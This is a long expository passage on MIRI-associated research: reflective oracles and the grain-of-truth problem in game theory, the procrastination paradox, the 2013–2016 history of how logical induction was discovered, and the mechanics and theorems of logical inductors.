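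*How to express self-referential probability* adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth. The resulting construction gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, which may be the whole range from 0 to 1. A reasoner of this kind avoids the contradiction by having no exact probability for those sentences, whereas the 2013 reasoner always has one but cannot state it exactly.

### Players who try to predict each other

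Two players who try to outguess each other create the same kind of loop. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagined the players as computer programs with unlimited time, each able to read the other's code. If the second program can predict that the first will play heads, it plays tails. But if the first can predict that, it plays tails too. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

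Classical game theory avoids the loop by letting players randomise and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. This doesn't explain why players who reason about each other would end up there. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer offered an explanation in 1993. Suppose people play the same game repeatedly, and each begins with a probability for every strategy the others might use, updates on what they do and chooses the best reply. If everyone gave some positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that for any small ε it eventually reaches a point where nobody could gain more than ε by switching. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a grain of truth.

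But the other players are also choosing best replies, so the set of strategies that a player considers possible has to include the best replies to beliefs about that same set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each does better by defecting. Their set contains the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good, and, for each round t, a version that starts defecting at round t even if the other player hasn't defected. A player who expects the other to use one of these strategies should cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect for good, which is also a strategy in the set. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other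 player's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set.

Larger sets tend to fail in the same way. A player who can predict every strategy that a program could follow cannot itself be a program, because another program could then compute its prediction and do the opposite. The set of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is too large for every member to have a positive probability. Between 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar, and Dean Foster with Peyton Young, published proofs that such a set cannot have various combinations of desirable properties.

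### An oracle that may toss a coin

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The best-known oracle can determine whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. It would not help here, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

The oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues defined can handle questions about programs that consult it. Each question consists of a program M, which may toss coins and use the same oracle, and a fraction p. The oracle answers 1 or 0 according to these rules:

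- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

An oracle that obeys these rules for every question is called reflective. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the last rule allows the oracle to answer randomly in that case.

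An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It scales its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of actions 1 and 0. This probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above ½, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

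Now suppose two such agents play matching pennies, with heads as action 1. The first plays heads with probability r and the second with probability q. Heads wins for the first player with probability q and tails with probability 1 − q, so its program outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2, which is q. The same calculation for the second player gives 1 − r. If q were above ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 to the first player, who would always play heads. Then r would be 1, so the second player's program would never output 1 and the second player would always play tails. That would make q equal to 0, a contradiction. If q were below ½, the same steps would lead to q = 1, so q must be ½. Similar reasoning gives r = ½. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the oracle supplies the randomness the players need to reach it.

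Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, again with a fixed-point argument, and that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

### From the oracle to a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can follow. It contains all ordinary computable strategies. It also contains the best replies, because such a program can predict the other players by averaging over all the strategies in the set, then choose an action by asking the oracle one question to compare two expected payoffs. Some of the programs never produce an output, but the oracle can assign the missing probability to one action or another, so each program still defines a strategy. The set is therefore closed under best replies, for any starting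 beliefs that a program could approximate from below.

"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" (2016) also proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A program can keep revising its guesses so that they approach the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close they are at any point. At stage k the program fills in a table of answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and discards the table if it already breaks the rules for a reflective oracle. If the table survives, the program extends it to the next question, and if no extension works, it backtracks. There are only finitely many tables at each stage, and a reflective oracle is known to exist, so the table for any given stage eventually stops changing. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains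 a longer treatment.

A grain of truth is not enough to bring players to an equilibrium when they do not know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies with dogmatic beliefs, meaning that each is nearly certain that departing from a particular routine will bring zero reward for ever. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win them all, but its beliefs keep it from trying anything else. Thompson sampling solves this problem. A player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes players explore enough to learn, and their play then approaches an equilibrium in any computable game.

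The 2016 paper also said that Kalai and Lehrer's original case, in which the players know the game, followed immediately. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and did not state or prove the original result fully correctly. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The new paper proves the result for known repeated games and extends limit-computable reflective oracles from questions with two possible outputs to questions with any finite number.

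The grain-of-truth problem now counts as solved, though the last part of the proof came nine years after the announcement. I think the solution's weakest point is that every player consults the same oracle. Many games have several equilibria, and different oracles pick different ones. If two drivers must each choose a side of the road, for example, both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. Players who share an oracle have in effect already agreed on which equilibrium to play, and the theory doesn't explain how strangers would reach that agreement.

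Researchers still use reflective oracles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google, uses them to build ideal agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. It can therefore cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, expecting the copy to do the same. The 2015 agents would defect because they consider only what their actions cause. A reflective oracle lets agents predict each other consistently, but how they act on those predictions depends on their decision theory.

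### Consistent beliefs that are still false

Reflective oracles also fail the button test, and in their case the reason is easy to see. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless line of agents. Each must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and may choose either way if that probability is exactly 1. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that agent 5 or a later one would press. The probability for agent 6 onwards would then also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press, which would make the first probability 1 after all. The oracle must therefore assign probability 1, at every point in the line, to a press from there on. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle can consistently predict a press that never happens, because each prediction is supported only by the next.

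One reply is that this requires an infinite line of successors. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent limits how often its successors may pass the task on, one of them does press the button. Fallenstein suggested requiring that actions far in the future have little effect on how good the outcome is, which would penalise endless delay. That would suit many goals, but it rules out an agent that cares as much about the distant future as about tomorrow.

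### Why these barriers moved

Both contradictions arose at a single point, where a probability exactly equals the number it is compared with. Researchers gave up precision there and kept almost everything else they wanted. For truth, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem supplied much of the rest of the solution. The theorem was about seventy years old, and John Nash had used it in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria, so it had already been applied to people who reason about each other. Logical induction later relied on continuity in a similar way.

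Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the group spent most of the week proving that one weakening after another could not work. They found one that looked promising a day after the workshop was due to end. When the draft appeared, a reader noticed that its main theorem was trivial as stated, because a missing mark restricted it to sentences that did not mention probabilities. The proof already covered the other sentences, so the repair was easy. This episode supports stating a requirement precisely enough for colleagues to attack it, and looking for tools in neighbouring fields.

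The case gives less reason to think that research can be aimed at a particular result. The group had wanted an agent that could trust its successors. They obtained a weakened version of truth, and the tool developed from it solved a problem economists had posed in 1993. They still did not have an agent that could trust its successors, because a fixed-point theorem can show that a set of beliefs is consistent without giving the agent any reason to think they are true.

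## How logical induction was found, 2013 to 2016

Logical induction is for reasoners who, unlike those in the fixed-point results, have limited time to think and therefore face logical uncertainty. Garrabrant found it in February 2016, more than two and a half years after he started thinking about the subject. Most of what we know about how he found it comes from his own account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, though forum posts and papers from those years establish several of the dates.

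### A first proposal and a lucky meeting

In June 2013 Garrabrant was thinking about how to merge two different probabilities for the same event. A reasoner might need to do this after assigning different probabilities to two sentences and then discovering that they are equivalent. Over the next year he developed a proposal for assigning probabilities to complete theories, which extend the axioms and prove or disprove every sentence. The method was to find a set of sentences of which exactly one must be true, check whether their probabilities add up to 1, adjust them if they don't, and repeat. He conjectured that the process would converge, but he didn't prove it.

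In December 2013 Garrabrant described the idea to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local Less Wrong meetup. Demski had published his own proposal for the same problem the year before, and thought Garrabrant's was either wrong or equivalent to it. Garrabrant now says that Demski was right and had the better proposal. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem. In April 2014 they started a local study group under MIRI's name, although Garrabrant had never been in touch with MIRI.

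By August they had given up on Garrabrant's proposal, because observing A → B could drastically lower the probability of B. This cannot happen in ordinary probability theory. B implies A → B, so learning A → B changes the probability of B from P(B) to P(B)/P(A → B), which is never smaller. For example, if B has probability 0.3 and A → B has probability 0.6, learning A → B should raise the probability of B to 0.5.

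That month they visited MIRI and presented the proposal anyway. During the visit somebody brought up a different kind of target, giving probability 1/10 to a sufficiently late digit of π being 0. In a post that MIRI later quoted, Garrabrant wrote that one common approach is to change the question by assuming that the reasoner already knows everything the axioms imply, and assigning probabilities only to the sentences the axioms leave open. That approach does not help with the digits of π, because the axioms settle them.

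### A test with a known answer

Soon after the visit, Garrabrant proposed the Benford test to the study group. It is named after Benford's law, under which the first digit in many naturally occurring collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30.1 per cent of the numbers start with 1 and 4.6 per cent with 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

Garrabrant set out the test in 2015 in a series of forum posts, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, which first stated it for Ackermann numbers. These grow so fast that the third is already a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. Nobody will ever write out such a number, so an efficient reasoner should give a probability of about 0.301 that its first digit is 1. The exception is when n is a power of 10, because the nth Ackermann number is then also a power of 10 and its first digit is certainly 1. A later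 post removed this exception by switching to a similar sequence, 3↑ⁿ3, which contains only powers of 3.

The algorithm being tested works through a list of all sentences. On day N, it must give a probability for the Nth sentence within a time limit fixed in advance as a function of N. It passes if its probabilities for the sentences "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" approach log₁₀(2), about 0.30103, as n grows.

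A programmer could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the code. The generalised test, which Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) defined in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, therefore requires the right answer for every sequence of sentences that looks to any fast program like the tosses of a biased coin. To make this precise, take any fast program that picks out some of the sentences, and let k be its length in bits. Among the first m sentences it picks, the fraction that are true has to stay within

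c · k · √(log log m) / √m

of the coin's probability p, with the same constant c for every program. Real coin tosses would stay within such a margin with probability 1. Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will find apparent patterns by luck.

Nobody has proved that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 behave like this. When readers of the forum post questioned the assumption for Ackermann numbers, they were told they could substitute any other sequence they believed to be pseudorandom. The generalised test does not depend on these digits, since it covers every sequence that meets the definition.

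### Six months of failure and an ugly success

In January 2015, in the middle of the group's six months of failure, MIRI released a report by Soares and Fallenstein stating that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed.

One natural idea was to adapt Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the terms so far and giving more weight to shorter programs. This works for an easier version of the test, in which the algorithm knows it will be judged only on the digit sentences, but it fails the full test. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), Garrabrant called this failure surprising and insightful.

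The algorithm he found in March 2015 has to deal with an old difficulty about probability. Any claim belongs to many classes of similar claims, each with its own frequency of truth. The published version tests every candidate probability P for a sentence in a contest between two programs. The challenger specifies a class that contains the sentence, and the defender responds with another such class. The algorithm then compares P with the fraction of sentences in both classes that are true. P scores badly if the two differ by more than chance would explain, or if the defender needs a long program to specify its class. The algorithm outputs the P that scores best against its strongest challenger.

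Suppose the sentence belongs to a coin-like sequence in which 30 per cent of the sentences are true. If P is 0.3, the defender can always name that sequence, because any part of it the challenger picks out will also be about 30 per cent true. If P is 0.5, the challenger names the sequence instead. Any class the defender names can then only pick out part of that sequence, which will also be about 30 per cent true, and the gap between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes harder to explain by chance as the evidence grows. So the algorithm settles on 0.3.

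When it goes through a class of sentences, it also stops at the first one it has not had time to prove or disprove and ignores the rest. Without this rule, the evidence could be biased. If true sentences in some class tend to have shorter proofs than false ones have disproofs, true sentences will be overrepresented among those settled so far.

Garrabrant thought this algorithm was ugly. He knew it would be a chore to write up, so he asked MIRI for a summer job turning it into a paper, and became a contractor instead. He posted a version in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* on 24 August 2015. Within a week, another forum post, *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*, showed that a quite different framework passed a version of the same test.

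At some point after May 2015, Garrabrant noticed a flaw that the test had hidden. In the original set-up, each sentence gets a probability on one day only, so nobody had to ask whether its probability converges over time. The 2015 paper avoids this limitation by looking at a sentence ψ, then "not not ψ", then "not not not not ψ" and so on, all of which mean the same thing. If ψ is provable, the algorithm's answers approach 1, and if ψ is disprovable, they approach 0. If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove ψ, it is unclear whether the answers converge, because the algorithm learns only from sentences it has proved or disproved.

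### Sensible in the end, but not before

Garrabrant changed the framework slightly so that he could compare his algorithm with Demski's earlier proposal, now known as the Demski prior. The two had opposite strengths and weaknesses.

It starts by generating programs at random from coin tosses, so that any particular 20-bit program turns up about once in a million tries. It treats each program's output as a list of supposedly true sentences. If the sentences are consistent with the axioms and with everything accepted so far, it accepts them. Otherwise it throws the program away. If this process continues forever, it produces a complete and consistent theory, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that the theory will contain it. These probabilities are coherent in the sense described earlier. No program can do all the consistency checks, but a program can search for contradictions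 a little longer each day, and its estimates then approach the right values. Garrabrant called this property "limit coherence".

Limit coherence only restricts where the probabilities end up. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that an algorithm could satisfy it by assigning any probability to a theorem until it finds a proof, then jumping to 1. If the theorem is about what some program will output, the algorithm may not give a sensible probability until it has run the program.

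Garrabrant now had one algorithm that did well on coin-like sentences and another that was coherent in the limit. His next goal was to do both at once, hoping this would force him to find something less hacky. The 2015 paper ends with the question of whether any program can pass the generalised test and also converge to coherent probabilities.

He took a first step at a MIRI summer programme in July 2015, when he defined a property that he later called inductive coherence. It applies to sequences of sentences that a program can list quickly, in the sense that the time it takes to reach the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The algorithm's probabilities on day n must satisfy three conditions:

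- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in such a sequence provably implies the next, the probability given to the nth sentence on day n approaches some fixed value.
- If three such sequences provably contain exactly one true sentence at each position, the three probabilities for position n approach a total of 1.

These conditions make the algorithm recognise some patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a program quickly lists an endless series of theorems whose shortest proofs get longer very quickly. If that series is the first sequence in the third condition and the other two sequences just repeat a contradiction, the contradictions' probabilities approach 0, so the theorems' probabilities must approach 1. This happens even though the algorithm may not find a proof of the nth theorem until long after day n.

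Garrabrant had a definition but no algorithm that met it. Fallenstein found one by modifying the Demski prior, which Garrabrant remembers happening a couple of months later. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gave the proof on 23 August 2015 and credited it mainly to Fallenstein. On day n the algorithm samples 2ⁿ random programs, so the sample will almost certainly eventually include the program that lists the theorems. Everything on that list is true, so only programs that output false statements can conflict with it. With enough time, the algorithm finds a contradiction and discards those programs. From then on it accepts each new theorem on the list without waiting for a proof.

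But inductive coherence doesn't require the algorithm to give a distant digit of π a 10 per cent chance of being 7. The two external reviewers in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) were not impressed either. One saw no reason to single out these three conditions, and objected that someone who stopped the algorithm early would have no idea how close its answer was to the final one. The other wanted a natural example in which the algorithm gave better probabilities than earlier methods. An internal reviewer also doubted that the result would help with safety, but thought it perhaps more interesting that MIRI had a second notion of good reasoning and was struggling to reconcile the two.

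### Getting rid of the trick

In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm for the Benford test at a seminar in Berkeley. It used sleeping experts, a set of hypotheses that can each make predictions on some days and abstain on others. A hypothesis that predicts one kind of sentence well can therefore abstain on the rest. He also noticed that a reflective oracle would give hypotheses access to the overall prediction, so a hypothesis could abstain by repeating it.

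He joined MIRI full time in December. By the end of that month he had described a harder test in *Benford Test with Gaps*. The new test mixes in sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Every known way of passing the old test depended on stopping at the first unsettled sentence, and this seemed to keep the algorithms from being coherent. Stopping no longer works when undecidable sentences are scattered through the sequence. If a third of the sentences look randomly true, a third false and a third undecidable, the algorithm's probabilities for them have to end up between 1/3 and 2/3.

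The post shows that no algorithm can always meet the stricter demand that its probabilities approach exactly 1/2, the share of true sentences among those that can be settled. The proof replaces the nth sentence, if it is undecidable, with "either the original sentence is true, or the algorithm gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times". If the algorithm went below 3/5 only finitely often, all but finitely many replacements would be equivalent to the originals. Its probabilities should then still approach 1/2, which would keep them below 3/5 from some point on, a contradiction. So the algorithm must go below 3/5 infinitely often, which makes all the replacement sentences true. Two thirds of the sequence is now true and the rest false, so the probabilities should approach 2/3, but they can't if they keep falling below 3/5.

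In January 2016 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed the harder test, using a lemma that his MIRI colleague Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose. They began to write a paper. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies the general problem of choosing between forecasters when results take longer and longer to arrive.

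Their example is a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and make all the predictions for a coin before they see how it landed. The best forecast is always 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4 each time. A gambler who always says "heads" does worse on average. But each new coin accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far, so whenever one lands heads, the gambler's average error falls to a tenth or less, and the gambler has a better record than the forecaster who says 1/2. Anyone who follows the forecaster with the best record will keep switching to gamblers.

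The solution is to score two forecasters only on a series of predictions that were each made after the previous result was known. A lucky guess about one coin then counts once instead of a million times. The resulting algorithm eventually matches any forecaster whose predictions are the best possible, but this may take an extremely long time. Garrabrant and colleagues also saw no reason to expect its probabilities to be coherent.

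### The walk to work

While walking to work in February 2016, Garrabrant noticed that his two targets were special cases of a single property. If each day's probabilities are treated as prices, a ticket that pays $1 if a sentence is true costs 40 cents when the sentence has probability 0.4. The property is that a gambler who starts with a limited sum, sees the prices each day and bets only when it seems worthwhile cannot make unlimited profits.

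A gambler can exploit an algorithm that fails the Benford test. Suppose 30 per cent of the sentences in a coin-like sequence are true, but the algorithm keeps pricing them at 40 cents. The gambler sells a ticket on each sentence and pays out $1 on three in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a ticket. If the stakes are small enough for the gambler to survive a run of bad luck, the profits grow without limit.

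A different kind of gambler can exploit an algorithm that is not coherent in the limit. If the price of one sentence keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, the gambler buys low and sells high. This works even if nobody can ever prove or disprove the sentence. The March 2015 algorithm had nothing to learn from in such cases. If the prices of a sentence and its negation settle at 40 and 50 cents, the gambler can buy both tickets for 90 cents, and the pair is worth $1 whichever sentence is true.

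The remaining step was to show that some algorithm could set prices that no gambler could exploit. Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office, and Taylor was the first to point out that they could use continuity, much as in the work on reflective oracles. A gambler who buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more will bet at every possible price. But if the gambler has to change gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, at some price in between they must do neither. The same day, Garrabrant and Taylor proved that there are prices that no gambler of this gradual kind can exploit, and that preventing exploitation by these gamblers is enough to meet both targets.

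The group spent the next six months tidying up the theory, but never had to improve the algorithm. The first version had basically all the properties in the final paper, which came out in September 2016.

MIRI's public announcements suggested a later date for the discovery. On 21 April 2016, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) presented the two partial solutions as perhaps MIRI's most significant results of the past year. Soares wrote that they seemed difficult to reconcile, and left open whether one algorithm could do both. According to Garrabrant, he and Taylor had already found such an algorithm two months earlier, but the group was unsure for much of that time whether to make it public. The February date therefore rests on his memory.

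### What led to the discovery

The best-supported explanation is that Garrabrant had two partial solutions that did not fit together and had decided to find one algorithm that did both jobs. The insight was about how the two jobs are related, so he could hardly have had it while working on only one. He and his co-authors had published the goal of combining them in 2015, so it was not invented in hindsight. He also guessed correctly that combining them would force out the hacks.

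The Benford test also helped by exposing bad ideas for six months and letting Garrabrant and Taylor check the new idea within a day. But passing it was not enough. The first algorithm to pass relied on a trick that later hindered progress, and if Garrabrant had stopped there, he would have had little more than a paper about the digits of very large numbers.

It is harder to say how much Garrabrant owed to luck and to other people. He says he was very lucky to meet Demski, who certainly gave him someone to work with, but the Demski prior was already in print, so he might have come across it anyway. Fallenstein and Taylor supplied proofs he did not have. Taylor's remark about continuity clearly saved time, though he might have thought of the point himself before long, since he had been using reflective oracles only three months earlier.

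There is less evidence about the role of betting arguments. A reader of Garrabrant's account asked how important Dutch-book arguments had been, meaning the classical arguments against beliefs that allow a guaranteed loss. The answer was "somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important", but it begins with "I predict", which sounds more like another reader's guess than a memory. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* appeared on the researchers' forum on 7 February 2016, so people around him were applying these arguments to logical uncertainty that same month. It is unknown whether this was before or after his walk to work.

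From May 2015, Garrabrant also used regular blog posts as a major way to motivate himself. In the post on gaps, he worked out what was wrong with his own method. But he started posting regularly within a few months of becoming a paid contractor, and by the end of the year he was working full time alongside Taylor and Fallenstein. A single history can't separate the effect of writing from the effects of time, money and good colleagues. This one does support setting a test that ideas can clearly fail, and continuing to search after one first passes.

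## How logical induction works and what it leaves undone

The definition that came to Garrabrant on his walk to work describes a game. A reasoner puts a price on every mathematical sentence, and computer programs bet against those prices. In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues defined the game precisely and gave an algorithm for setting the prices. They also proved that a reasoner has many other good properties if no efficient program can exploit its prices.

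### The rules of the game

The game needs a source of settled facts, called a deductive process. This is a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the reasoner posts its probabilities as prices for shares, which work like the $1 tickets described earlier. It must buy or sell any number of shares at the posted price.

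A trader is a program that writes an order each day. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The order contains formulas that use the prices up to and including that day's to set how many shares to buy or sell. For example, a trader might compare the prices of a sentence φ and "not not φ", then buy shares in the cheaper one and sell the same number in the more expensive one, with the number of shares equal to the gap in price. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.60, it trades a fifth of a share each way and makes 4 cents, whatever φ means.

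Some sentences will never appear on the list and neither will their negations, so the rules need a way to value shares that may never pay out. They value shares using "worlds", each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if its labels follow the usual meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and make everything on that day's list true. The labels may still conflict in subtler ways. For example, a world in which the same digit of π is both 7 and 8 stays plausible until the list rules it out, because the reasoner has not yet had time to find the conflict.

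A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a floor but no ceiling. The logical induction criterion is then one sentence:

**No efficient trader exploits the prices.**

A sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and the proof appears on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $10 by then, which is the most it could have lost. Its 20 shares are now worth $20, and every later purchase adds a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader exploits these prices because its losses are limited while its profits grow without bound.

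Traders can also profit from sentences that never get settled. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30 cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The floor on losses keeps reckless traders from counting as exploiters. A trader who buys a share in an undecidable sentence every day has unlimited gains in some plausible worlds but unlimited losses in others. Because only unlimited gains count as exploitation, the reasoner can make mistakes as long as no trader with limited losses can make unlimited gains from them.

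### Why the criterion covers both earlier targets

The criterion requires both coherence in the limit and success on the Benford test.

If a sentence and its negation each cost $0.45, a trader can buy both for $0.90. Exactly one of them is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 even before either is proved, and the two prices must approach a total of $1. Similar traders push the price of every theorem towards $1. If two sentences φ and ψ provably cannot both be true, traders also push the price of "φ or ψ" towards the sum of their separate prices. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that conditions of this kind are enough to make probabilities coherent.

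The trader that profits from endless swings in a price by buying low and selling high must never hold more than one share. If it bought and sold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, its possible losses would grow without limit along with its profits.

In the Benford test, the trader sells overpriced shares. If the reasoner prices each of a run of pseudorandom sentences at 0.50, but only 30.1 per cent of them are true, the trader gains an average of 0.50 − 0.301, or 0.199, a share.

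Because these sentences take a very long time to settle, a trader that sold one share a day would build up ever more open bets, and in some plausible world it would lose them all. The trader in the proof therefore limits its open bets to one share in total. Each day it spends a limited number of steps checking which old bets have been settled, and it sells more only as room becomes available. It may wait a million days between sales, but the delay does not matter because the criterion has no deadline.

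The trader also cannot have bad luck in choosing when to sell, because the paper calls a sequence pseudorandom only if the same share of sentences is true in every part that an efficient rule can pick out, including rules that look at the prices. The sentences the trader sells are therefore also true 30.1 per cent of the time. The reasoner can avoid losing unlimited money only if its price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.301.

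### Why traders must respond gradually

The formulas in a trader's order must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares. Without this rule, no prices could meet the criterion.

A trader can exploit the sentence "my price today is below 0.50" by buying one share at any price below 0.50 and selling one at 0.50 or above. If the reasoner sets the price at 0.49, the sentence is true and the trader makes 51 cents. If the reasoner sets it at 0.50, the sentence is false and the trader keeps the 50 cents it received. The reasoner loses money at every possible price, and with a new sentence of this kind each day, its losses grow without limit.

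A smooth version of the same trader buys one share at 0.49 or below, sells one at 0.51 or above, and changes its order steadily in between. At 0.495 it buys half a share, and at 0.50 it doesn't trade, so the reasoner can post 0.50 and lose nothing.

With many sentences, the reasoner needs a set of prices that work together. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and stops at 0 or 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler relative of the theorem behind the probabilistic truth result, implies that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged.

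The trader cannot gain at those prices. If it still buys shares in a sentence, the price must already be 1, since otherwise the rule would have raised it. The trader then pays a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar. If it still sells, the price must already be 0, so it receives nothing for a share on which it may owe a dollar.

Brouwer's theorem does not give a way to find these prices, but a program can find others that are nearly as good. It tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The order mentions only finitely many sentences, so the program has only finitely many cases to check for each set. Over all days, the trader gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1.

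### Defending against every trader at once

That method works against one known trader. To deal with all of them, the algorithm combines them into one.

1. **List the efficient traders.** No program can tell in general whether another program is efficient. The algorithm avoids the question by listing every pair of a program and a time limit of the permitted kind. It runs the program for that long and treats it as making no trade if it has not produced a valid order by then. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
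2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader, the algorithm makes copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could take its losses past its budget in some plausible world. A trader that never risks as much as $7 behaves exactly as before in its $7 copy.
3. **Combine them.** The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and trader k joins on day k. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader can never lose more than that.
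4. **Set the prices.** Each day the algorithm works out the combined trader's order and searches for prices at which it gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

Suppose some efficient trader exploited these prices. One of its copies would have a large enough budget to exploit them too. That copy has a fixed weight in the combined trader, so its contribution to the combined gains would still be unlimited. The other copies lose at most $2 between them, so the combined trader would also have unlimited gains. But step 4 keeps its gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

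The algorithm starts without any knowledge of arithmetic. It may be given only statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", and it works with any deductive process. This generality matters because a method designed for a single list of facts could meet the criterion by having the answers built in. The facts need not be mathematical, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they could be readings from a webcam.

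### What every logical inductor learns

The paper's theorems apply to any reasoner that meets the criterion, not just to this algorithm. The most striking are about patterns that the reasoner learns before they are proved.

A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. Running it on input n would prove the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", but might take far longer than n days. Yet the probability a logical inductor gives the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these sentences for less than 1 and waiting for the proofs. "Logical Induction" compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

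The same holds for relationships between sentences. The inductor may be unable to predict which of the three outputs the program will give for input n, but its probabilities for them will add up to nearly 1. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the sum of its probabilities for each group will approach 3, even while it cannot predict which three are true. These results include the inductive coherence that Garrabrant defined in 2015 and go well beyond it.

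Logical inductors are also calibrated if the share of true sentences converges. In that case, about 80 per cent of the sentences to which they assign a probability of about 80 per cent are true. The share may not converge if the sentences come in ever larger blocks that are true or false together, as with the repeated coin tosses in Garrabrant's work on delayed results. A logical inductor can then look very badly calibrated for long periods, though its probability for each new sentence still approaches the right value of one half.

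The probabilities of sentences that the axioms leave open never approach 0 or 1. If one approached 0, a trader could buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and keep buying each time the price halved. The trader would spend at most $1 and end up with unlimited shares, all worth $1 in a world that always remains plausible. The limiting probability of any sentence the axioms do not refute is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed constant. Simple sentences therefore have a higher minimum probability than complicated ones. Conditioning on an open sentence adds it as a new axiom, and the result is again a logical inductor.

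For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over PA is nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols. But by Gödel's theorem, PA leaves the sentence "PA is consistent" open, so the inductor's probability for that sentence stays strictly between 0 and 1 forever.

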